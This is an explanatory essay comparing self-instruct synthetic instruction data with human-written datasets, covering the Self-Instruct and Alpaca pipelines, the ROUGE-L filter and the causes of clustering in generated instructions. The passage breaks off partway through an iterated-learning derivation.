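# Self-instruct data and human-written instruction data: diversity, clustering and effects on fine-tuned language models

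## Instruction data and who writes it

Instruction data is the text from which a language model learns to do what people ask of it. Each example pairs an instruction, such as a question or a request for a poem, with a response that carries it out. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and fine-tune it on thousands or millions of these pairs. People can write the pairs by hand. Since the end of 2022, developers have also used self-instruct, a method in which they show a language model a few human-written tasks and have it produce tens of thousands more.

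Self-instruct data is cheap to produce, but it tends to cluster around similar tasks. A simple comparison of human-written and synthetic data can't show whether this clustering does any harm, because the two usually differ in several ways at once. The instructions have different authors, and often the responses do too. One set may cover a wider range of tasks, and one may have better responses.

### Instruction tuning

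A base model that reads "What is the capital of Peru?" may well carry on with "What is the capital of Chile?", since lists of quiz questions run like that. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches it to answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, describe a typical recipe. They turn each pair into one sequence of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), with markers that show where the user's turn stops and the assistant's starts. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and only the tokens of the response count towards it:

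$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to it. The factor $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to a response and 0 if it belongs to an instruction.

The response to the question about Peru might be "Lima", followed by a marker that ends the turn. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker 0.9, the loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.9, or about 0.80. If training raises the probability of "Lima" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.21. The words of the question don't add to the loss, however low their probability under the model. In a longer conversation, the loss includes all the assistant's replies, each predicted from the whole conversation before it.

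So the model never practises writing instructions. It learns to copy the responses, including their wording, length, tone and mistakes, and the instructions determine the situations in which it practises this. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) call the model that writes the responses the teacher and the model that learns to imitate them the student.

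### Two authors for each pair

Human-written instructions can be paired with answers written by either a person or a model. For example, someone might ask for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old could understand. On the website of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, another volunteer may write the answer. On one of the free chatbots used to collect the WildChat dataset, GPT-4 may write it, and a model fine-tuned on that answer learns to write like GPT-4.

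A model can write the instructions as well as the responses. For Alpaca, a 2023 dataset, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote both, starting from human-written seed tasks. Magpie drew its instructions from an instruction-tuned chat model and had the same model answer them.

The table sorts some well-known datasets by who wrote them. Information on authorship and size comes from Ma and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, and the average lengths come only from Wang and colleagues.

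| Dataset | Instructions by | Responses by | Examples | Instruction length | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | company staff | company staff | 15,011 | 118.1 | 91.3 |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | volunteers | 34,795 | 34.8 | 212.5 |
| ShareGPT | chatbot users | various models | 168,864 | 71.0 | 357.8 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | chatbot users | 25 models | 1,000,000 | – | – |
| WildChat | chatbot users | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 529,428 | – | – |
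| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 27.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 28.0 | 161.8 |
| Magpie-Pro-Filtered | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 300,000 | – | – |

The lengths are reliable only for comparing one row with another. Answer length varies even among human-written datasets, since OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote more than twice as much per response as Dolly's staff. Dolly's instructions are probably long partly because contributors pasted Wikipedia passages into some of them. The two Alpaca rows allow a cleaner comparison because their instructions are practically the same, and GPT-4's answers are two and a half times as long as those of text-davinci-003. Anyone who compares a model trained on Alpaca with one trained on OpenAssistant is therefore also comparing training on short answers with training on answers three times as long.

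No dataset in either paper pairs model-written instructions with answers that people wrote from scratch. The likely reason is cost, because writing answers takes more work than writing instructions.

Instructions and responses can also be separated after they have been collected. Ma and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They removed the conversations flagged as toxic, which left 732,392, then kept only the first user message from each and removed duplicates, which left 453,889 human-written instructions. They replaced the original answers with new ones from two newer models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, each of which answered every instruction. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the two resulting datasets have the same human instructions but responses from different models.

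### How people's writing gets into a dataset

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversation trees built by more than 13,500 volunteers. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, which is the root of the tree. Others write competing replies to it as the assistant, and others write follow-ups as the user. Any path down from the root reads as a conversation. The website split this work into small tasks so that nobody had to finish a whole conversation.

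Writing opening prompts was so popular that the site ran a lottery to pick which ones to continue. As a result, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees in the full collection consist of a single prompt that the lottery did not select. Only 10,968 trees are complete, and these contain 92,365 of the 161,443 messages. The messages span 35 languages, though most are in English or Spanish.

Volunteers also reviewed each other's messages by flagging spam, scoring qualities such as creativity and helpfulness on five-point scales (461,292 ratings in all), and ranking competing replies. Developers can use the rankings to keep only the highest-ranked path through each tree, as Kilcher and colleagues did for one of their own models. LAION, the organisation that hosts the project's guidelines, told volunteers to write diverse and challenging prompts, and to stay polite as the assistant even when the user was not.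 Some of the variety in OpenAssistant's instructions and some of the sameness in the manner of its replies are therefore deliberate.

The volunteers were less diverse than their number suggests. A small group of very active users wrote a large share of the messages. Among the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Such a survey over-represents the most active people, but they also wrote the most messages.

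The software firm Databricks created the Dolly dataset in 2023 because it wanted data that businesses could use freely, and OpenAI's terms forbade them to train competing models on ChatGPT's output. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), management asked the firm's 5,000 employees to write the data and presented the job as a kind of game. Wang and colleagues classify Dolly as crowdsourced, though its writers were employees rather than the usual strangers recruited on the internet. The chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

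Employees wrote pairs in eight categories: brainstorming, classification, summarisation, information extraction, free generation, questions with and without a reference text, and an open category for anything else. Databricks told them to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia and not to use generative AI. Halfway through, it also let them answer colleagues' questions, so even in Dolly an instruction and its response may have different authors. The company kept its guidelines short to get more tasks finished, and warns that this may have made the data somewhat less consistent.

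User logs are different because nobody writes them as training data. *WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from two free online chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the main WildChat corpus has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from up to 210,000 distinct IP addresses, through a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna and through Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. A third approach is to gather conversations that users have chosen to publish through a link. ShareGPT was built this way, as was the more recent *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which has 142,808 conversations with five commercial chatbots up to October 2025.

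These requests are useful because they are real, but they come from an unusual set of people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that a free chatbot with no login may draw users with lower incomes, users in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and users who want to push the model towards explicit or prohibited material. Some of the traffic may not come from people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses in a later, larger release of WildChat, and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

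### Crowd workers who use chatbots

All of this assumes that people asked to write text for a dataset write it themselves. That assumption was fairly safe in 2021 but already less safe in early 2023, when OpenAssistant and Dolly were being created. OpenAssistant openly includes 8,576 synthetic messages, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools to write others.

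The most recent broad evidence comes from Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, who surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written with a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The tell-tale signs were mostly matters of style or speed, but about a third of the 44 also noticed that different workers' answers were strikingly alike. Most then threw the suspect answers out. Six kept them without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in this very survey.)

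It is less clear how many crowd workers use language models to write their answers. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% relied on them to produce text, according to Velutharambath and colleagues. Xu, Zhang and Alvero asked about 800 people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and promised that an honest answer would not count against them. Nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

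A lower figure comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which used keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. The method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and it would also count people who pasted text from other sources. The two Prolific figures don't really conflict, since one is the share of people who have ever used a chatbot to answer and the other is the share caught doing so in a particular study.

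Surveys that a chatbot fills in entirely seem to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked non-human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowd-work site. The low figure deserves some caution because Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers check its detector.

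Most of these numbers concern research surveys, not the writing of instruction data. But writing instructions is longer and duller work than most surveys, and a chatbot does it very well, so I would guess the temptation to use one is at least as strong. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of OpenAI's contractors, too, had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work.

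Chatbots also influence human-written instruction data. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) built a Polish dataset largely by hand, and remark in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* that human authors now have to learn the style of chatbot answers to write them. The "organic" portion of their dataset, which they credit to people, also includes dialogues in which an early version of their own model drafted the replies and annotators corrected them. Whether such replies count as human-written depends on the definition.

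### Comparing instructions by meaning

Whoever wrote them, two instructions can ask for the same thing in different words, and any measure of diversity has to cope with that. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network computes from a text. The network has learned to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ measures how far their directions differ:

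$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The questions "How long should I boil an egg?" and "What is the cooking time for eggs in hot water?" have no words in common, so a measure of shared words would rate them as unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but in a simplified two-dimensional example, the network might give the first question the vector (3, 4) and the second (4, 3). Their cosine distance would be 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and they would count as near-duplicates. A request to translate a contract into French might get (4, −3), at a distance of 1 from the first question. These numbers depend on the network that computes the embeddings, so distances from two different networks are not comparable.

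Each instruction in a dataset can be embedded as a point. In a clustered dataset, the points form dense groups with few points between them. Human-written data has such groups too. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, found a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

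## How a self-instruct pipeline turns seed tasks into a dataset

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) expanded 175 hand-written tasks into more than 52,000. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, generated all the new tasks, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on them.

Self-Instruct aims to reduce the human work of thinking up new tasks and answering them. It also suggests that people who write tasks by hand mostly stick to those popular in language-processing research.

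### From seed tasks to new instructions

A task in this pipeline has an instruction and one or more instances. Each instance has an output, which is the response, and usually an input that the instruction applies to. For "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list of numbers and the output is the same list in order. Some tasks can be written with or without a separate input. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same task could read "Write an essay about the following topic", with "school safety" as the input. The researchers allowed both forms to vary the format too.

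The Self-Instruct researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets, and gave each task one instance. The seeds range from finding the four smallest perfect numbers to turning down a job offer by email. Twenty-five are classification tasks, which have a small, fixed set of possible answers. The choice of seeds matters because the model is more likely to write coding tasks when its prompt contains some.

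GPT-3 could only continue text, so the researchers presented the job of writing new instructions as an unfinished list. Each prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", gives eight numbered instructions, and breaks off after "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list from there and is stopped if it reaches task 16, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions. Six of the eight examples are seed tasks chosen at random. The other two are instructions that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds, which the researchers included to promote diversity.

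Generating 52,445 new instructions at seven per prompt takes at least 7,493 prompts. Each prompt contained six seed instructions, so the average seed instruction appeared in more than 250 prompts. Only the two generated examples in each prompt could add anything that was not in the seeds.

### Writing the inputs and outputs

Next, GPT-3 sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and all others. Its prompt contains 31 correctly labeled seed instructions: 12 classification tasks, such as "Detect if the Reddit thread contains hate speech", and 19 other tasks, such as "Rank these countries by their population".

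The pipeline needs this step because the order in which GPT-3 writes an instance affects what it writes. The natural order is to write the input first, such as a list of numbers, and then the output, such as the sorted list. This works for most tasks but worked poorly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a sentence without any, so the correct output was nearly always the same. A model fine-tuned on these instances could learn to give that answer regardless of the sentence.

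For classification tasks, the researchers therefore used an output-first approach, in which GPT-3 writes the possible labels and then an input to fit each one. One example in the prompt gives the label "mixed", followed by a sentence that praises a restaurant's flavour but complains about its slow service. The output-first approach guarantees some examples of every label GPT-3 lists. It would work badly for open-ended tasks, because there is no short list of possible emails or stories, and GPT-3 would have to write a whole article to fit a finished summary.

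### Filtering, and the return to the pool

A new instruction joins the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. The researchers also threw out instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 handles only text. They removed instances that were exact duplicates or that gave different outputs for the same input. In his dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) mentions a few cruder checks, such as dropping instructions of extreme length and outputs that repeat the input.

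Accepted instructions can then serve as examples in later prompts, so each round influences the next. Wang released the code as four scripts under the username yizhongw (2022). In outline, the pipeline works like this:

```
pool = 175 seed instructions

while the pool is smaller than the target:
    examples = 6 random seeds + up to 2 random generated instructions
    candidates = GPT-3's continuation of the list of examples
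    for each candidate:
        if it has no banned keyword
           and ROUGE-L(candidate, p) < 0.7 for every p in pool:
               add it to the pool

for each generated instruction in the pool:
    if GPT-3 labels it as classification:
        write the possible labels, then an input for each
    else:
        write an input if the task needs one, then the output
    remove duplicate, contradictory and malformed instances
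```

### The ROUGE-L rule

ROUGE-L is the score that decides whether two instructions are too alike. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), devised it for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a text $X$ of $m$ words and a text $Y$ of $n$ words,

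$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m+n}$$

Lin's general formula can give $R$ more weight than $P$, but the version here weights them equally, as Stanford's code for Alpaca does. The score runs from 0, for texts with no word in common, to 1, for identical texts. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with two other sentences. "Police kill the gunman" shares three of four words in the same order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" scores 0.5, because "the gunman" and "police" are in reverse order and only the longer match counts.

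In Self-Instruct, a new instruction must score below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about autumn leaves" and GPT-3 generates "Compose a brief verse on falling foliage". Each has seven words, and the only one they share is "a". Both $P$ and $R$ are 1/7, so the score is about 0.14. The new instruction passes, and the dataset now has the same task twice.

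The rule can also reject a useful instruction. "Write a short poem about tax law" shares its first five words with the instruction about leaves and scores 5/7, or about 0.71, so the filter rejects it, even though a poem about tax law would have added far more to the dataset than a second one about autumn.

The 0.7 limit allows a lot of repeated wording. The average instruction in the finished dataset has about 16 words. Two instructions of that length that share 11 words in the same order score 0.69, so both stay in. The rule removes near-copies, as intended, but nothing in the pipeline compares what instructions mean.

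### What GPT-3 produced

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, for around $600 in OpenAI fees. Of the instances, 35,878 have no input. The outputs are short, averaging 18.9 words. GPT-3 labelled 11,584 of the instructions (22%) as classification tasks, compared with 14% of the seeds.

To check quality, one of the researchers took 200 random instructions, with one instance of each, and judged every part:

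| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all the parts valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at generating tasks than at completing them. In the dataset, the output for the instruction "What is your salary?" is a piece of Python code. Another instruction, "The house on fire! go!", makes no sense, but GPT-3 still generated advice to fetch a pan of water from the kitchen.

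With 200 samples, the margin of error on the 54% is about seven points either way. A single co-author made the judgements, which may be lenient. One task listed as valid in every part is an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that ends with the lace wrapped several times around the shoe. Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples are still useful for training because they have the right format or are partly correct. They also had text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 did better after training on the new versions, so the errors evidently made the original data somewhat less effective.

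To assess diversity, the researchers first used a parser to find the main verb of each instruction and its direct object, such as "write" and "essay". About half the instructions (26,559) have this structure. "Write", "give", "find" and "create" are among the most common verbs. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, account for 14% of the dataset, which the researchers present as a sign of variety.

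That percentage is low partly because half the instructions have no such verb and object to count. The same 80 pairs account for more than a quarter of the instructions that do. The count is also a poor guide to what the tasks are about. "Write a poem" and "compose a verse" count as different pairs, while all requests to write a function count as the same pair, whatever the function is for.

They also measured how similar the new instructions were to the seeds by taking each one's highest ROUGE-L score against any of the 175 seeds. More than half scored below 0.3. The same comparison between the seeds and 252 test instructions that team members had written separately gave an average of 0.34. GPT-3 was clearly not just copying the seeds with a word or two changed. But a paraphrase like the one about falling foliage would also score below 0.3, and the comparison doesn't measure how similar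 the generated instructions are to each other, which matters more for clustering.

### Teaching itself, or learning from a stronger model

In the original method, the same base model, GPT-3, is both teacher and student. GPT-3 could often do a task when the prompt included a few worked examples, but with only an instruction it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop at the right point. The pipeline supplies those examples while GPT-3 generates the data, and fine-tuning then trains it to respond without them. Any gain comes from making better use of abilities that GPT-3 already had.

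Many people now think of self-instruct as using a stronger teacher model to expand the seed tasks. That approach came with *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), although Unnatural Instructions had already used a tuned generator at about the same time as *Self-Instruct*. *Alpaca* started from the same 175 seeds as *Self-Instruct* but used text-davinci-003 to write the new tasks, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, on the results. Stanford lists the other changes in the project's documentation, and the details are in its code.

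| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-3 (base model) | text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) |
| Student | GPT-3 | LLaMA 7B |
| Examples in each prompt | 6 seed and 2 generated instructions | 3 seed tasks with inputs and outputs |
| Most new tasks per prompt | 7, instructions only | 16, with inputs and outputs |
| Separate handling of classification | yes | no |
| Instances per instruction | 1.6 on average | 1 |
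| Cost of generation | about $600 | under $500 |

Most of these changes save money. Text-davinci-003 could follow an explicit list of requirements, so Alpaca's pipeline requested about 20 complete tasks at a time, and the model wrote each task's instruction, input and output together. Stanford describes this as generating 20 instructions at once, but the count includes the three seeds, and the code stops generation at number 20. The total cost fell by less than one might expect from the batching, though Alpaca's responses were also longer.

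Alpaca drops the classification step, so it always generates inputs before outputs. GPT-3 had trouble generating examples with grammatical errors in that order. A tuned model may be less prone to the problem, and the explicit prompt may help, but Alpaca's pipeline has no safeguard against one-sided labels.

Stanford's Alpaca code also dropped the step that returns accepted tasks to the prompts, so every prompt draws its three examples from the seeds alone. New instructions still join the pool, but only so that the ROUGE-L filter can compare later ones with them. Alpaca therefore used the same kind of prompt throughout generation, whereas in *Self-Instruct* a quarter of the examples in a prompt could be tasks GPT-3 had written.

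Sampling, by contrast, became less restrictive. Wang and colleagues had limited GPT-3 to the most likely next tokens that together made up half the probability. The default settings in Stanford's code let text-davinci-003 sample any token in proportion to its probability, which allows more unusual wording and tasks.

The code discards any instruction of three words or fewer, or of more than 150, and any that contains one of 18 words or phrases, including "map", "music" and "plot". The word list was meant to exclude tasks that a text-only model cannot do, but it would also remove a request to summarise the plot of *Hamlet*. Another rule drops instructions that begin with "Write a program", because the teacher kept adding those words to existing tasks, which made it unclear whether the response should be a program or its result.

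Roughly 40% of Alpaca's instructions have an input. Stanford reports that a preliminary study found the data "much more diverse" than the original Self-Instruct data. The evidence is another chart of verbs and objects, with the same weaknesses as the first.

Unlike GPT-3, which was fine-tuned on its own answers, LLaMA 7B was fine-tuned on answers from text-davinci-003, which had much more training in following instructions. Taori and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model usually gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, which they attribute to the short outputs of text-davinci-003.

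Researchers have continued to use the original recipe with other models. *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) kept the 175 seeds, the prompts with six human-written and two generated instructions, and the 0.7 limit. It replaced GPT-3 with three small open models, two from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral, and used reinforcement learning to improve the inputs and outputs. Each model wrote 15,000 instructions, which took about 20 days.

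Roy and colleagues then compared each new instruction with its closest match in the data that GPT-3 had written for *Self-Instruct*. The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.62, not far below the level at which the original filter would have rejected the instruction as a near-copy. They take this as evidence that small models can write good instructions. Some close matches are expected among 52,000 instructions. Still, different models from different companies, starting from the same seeds, often produced much the same wording as GPT-3.

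## Why generated instructions bunch together

The small models in *REFINE-AF* used the same seeds as GPT-3, so the seeds are an obvious possible cause of the overlap in the instructions they generated. But language models also learn from much the same web text, so they may generate similar tasks whatever the seeds are. Researchers have tested some of the suspected causes by experiment, but there are only arguments for others.

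### The same seeds in every prompt

Self-Instruct picks six of its 175 seeds for each prompt, so any one seed has a 3.4% chance of appearing. The pipeline never removes a seed from the pool, so each one appears about 343 times in 10,000 prompts. Each prompt has room for only two generated instructions. Once there are 10,000 of them, each has a 0.02% chance of appearing in the next prompt, about 1/170 of a seed's chance. Alpaca's prompts include any given seed half as often, but all their examples are seeds.

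Wang and colleagues reason that more diverse seeds will lead to more diverse tasks. This is plausible, but they infer it from how prompting works rather than from an experiment with different seeds. Kim, Kim and Lee make a similar assumption in *SeDi-Instruct* (2025). Their pipeline records how many instructions generated from each seed pass the filter, and replaces the seeds that do worst.

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) report some direct evidence of copying in *BARE*. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B generate several kinds of training data, with three examples in each prompt. On coding questions, the base model repeated phrases from the examples. GPT-3 was also a base model, so it may well have repeated phrases from its seed tasks.

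Changing the examples doesn't reliably make the outputs more varied, though. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a new random set of examples for each call, the average cosine similarity between its emails fell from 0.574 to 0.511, but the similarity between its maths problems rose from 0.427 to 0.463. (Similarity here is one minus the cosine distance, so higher means more alike.) If fixed examples were the main cause of the sameness, both numbers should have fallen.

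### Repeats from one call to the next

A model starts every call with no memory of earlier ones. If it gets the same prompt again, it has the same probability of writing each possible task. Call these probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$; the chance that two calls produce the same task is then

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose a teacher model could write 1,000 different tasks, one per call. If all were equally likely, two calls would produce the same task 0.1% of the time, and 1,000 calls would yield about 632 different tasks. If ten of the tasks shared half the probability equally, two calls would produce the same task 2.5% of the time, and 1,000 calls would yield about 400 different tasks. Changing the seeds in the prompt shifts the probabilities, but a very likely task can remain likely under many prompts.

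Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured such repeats. They asked GPT-5-mini for five ideas at a time in 200 separate calls, then checked how many ideas from the last 50 calls were near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50. The share was 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science, 8.4% for creative writing prompts, and an average of 5.6% over three runs for ideas about sustainable packaging. Seeds can't explain these repeats, because the requests were for ideas on a topic rather than continuations of a list of seeds.

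The exact figures are less certain. The exam result comes from a single run, and two instructions count as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.85, a measure that depends on the embedding network. In one packaging run, switching to another network cut the share of near-duplicates from 4% to 0.8%.

The number of instructions that self-instruct's filter rejects is a rough count of repeats. Kim and colleagues report that the pipeline has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and that the share rejected rises as the dataset grows. Some of that rise is automatic, because each new instruction has more old ones to match. But even when they relaxed the ROUGE-L limit from 0.7 to 0.85, the filter still rejected about a fifth of the output, and two instructions that score above 0.85 are almost the same sentence.

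### Why tuned models repeat themselves more

Instruction tuning makes a model better at writing a sensible task and, in most comparisons, worse at writing a different one each time. Zhu and colleagues found this in three of the four kinds of data for which they measured similarity:

| Generated data | Average similarity, tuned model | Average similarity, base model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.450 | 0.350 |
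| Newsgroup messages | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| School maths problems | 0.421 | 0.313 |
| Coding questions | 0.389 | 0.468 |

The coding questions are the exception, where the base model copied its examples. The comparison otherwise put the base model at a disadvantage, because it ran at a lower temperature, which makes output less random. In 500 newsgroup messages, the base model covered 19 of the 20 newsgroups, while the tuned model covered at most 14.

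Other kinds of text show the same gap. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that tuned models tell less varied stories than their base versions, and that larger tuned models mostly do worse than smaller ones.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other tuned models also each gave one number disproportionately often.

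They also gave GPT-4o explicit odds. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for the whole distribution in a single call, it gave the correct one. They measured the errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, so answering A every time scores 0.3. Over five such tasks, the distance averaged 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 when the model described the distribution in one call.

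The gap also appeared in a harder test, where GPT-4o had to supply the odds itself instead of repeating them from the prompt. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, its descriptions were at a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different personas, one call each.

To see whether tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their tuned versions. The average distance was about 0.2 for every base model, but rose to 0.34 for tuned Llama, 0.45 for tuned Mistral and 0.54 for tuned Qwen. In the OLMo 2 model family, it grew at each stage of training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen with extra training on code, but no instruction tuning, showed no such increase,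 scoring 0.168. The base models were still not good samplers, since all three failed both tasks with five unequal options.

These tests used numbers and survey answers, and Jang and colleagues say only that their findings might affect synthetic training data. Self-instruct also asks for several tasks in one call, which is closer to describing a distribution than to sampling from it. Listing many examples in one call also scored 0.03. I therefore expect the tasks within one list to be fairly varied, and most repeats to come from different calls.

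The data used for tuning may be part of the explanation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through their training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety as the average cosine distance between the answers. Fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's variety. A version whose data came from more sources had lost 38% after the same stage, but the comparison isn't clean because that version started from the weights of the two-teacher version. Later training brought both to about a third of the base model's variety. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

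Simple frequency in the tuning data can't fully explain the bunching. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five prompts as plain as "Write a story", 1,000 times each per model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels.

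Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, only 3,053 (3.8%) contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data, but stayed far below 88%. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving a small stock of safe stories. They did not test this, and they could trace the words for only one of the four models.

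All this should affect Alpaca more than the original Self-Instruct data because Alpaca's teacher model was fine-tuned, although Alpaca's looser sampling may have offset some of the effect.

### A filter that compares words

The filter determines which repeats stay in the dataset, though it doesn't create them. ROUGE-L detects only repeated wording, so over thousands of rounds the filter selects for paraphrases, such as the request for a verse about foliage.

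Paraphrases can pass a filter that limits ROUGE-L scores to 0.7. *SAUL* (2026), a study of how to make models forget things, used a GPT model to paraphrase 1,017 questions. The average ROUGE-L score between a question and its paraphrase was 0.499, while the average similarity of their embeddings was 0.929. These paraphrases were meant to share few words with the originals, so a teacher model's accidental repeats may overlap more.

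*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, reports that paraphrased duplicates were common in its sources of maths problems. The developers switched to embeddings to find them because exact matching and edit distance missed copies with renamed variables or light rewording.

Tuned teacher models make this weakness worse. Karouzos and colleagues found that with training, Olmo 3's wording stayed as varied or became more so, while its meaning became less varied. On creative writing prompts, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average cosine distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A word-based filter would pass most of the reasoning version's stories despite their similarity in meaning.

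### Accepted tasks that return to the prompt

Self-Instruct prompts the model with eight example tasks, two of which the model generated earlier. If many of the accepted tasks ask for poems, more prompts will include such tasks, and the model may generate still more of them. This explanation is mostly theoretical.

The theory comes from research on iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the main result. Suppose each learner sees some data $d$, picks a hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule, and produces new data from it for the next learner. If the first learner's hypotheses follow the prior $p(h)$, the beliefs held before seeing any data, then the probability that the next learner picks $h'$ is

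$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\, p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h' \mid d) = p(h')$$

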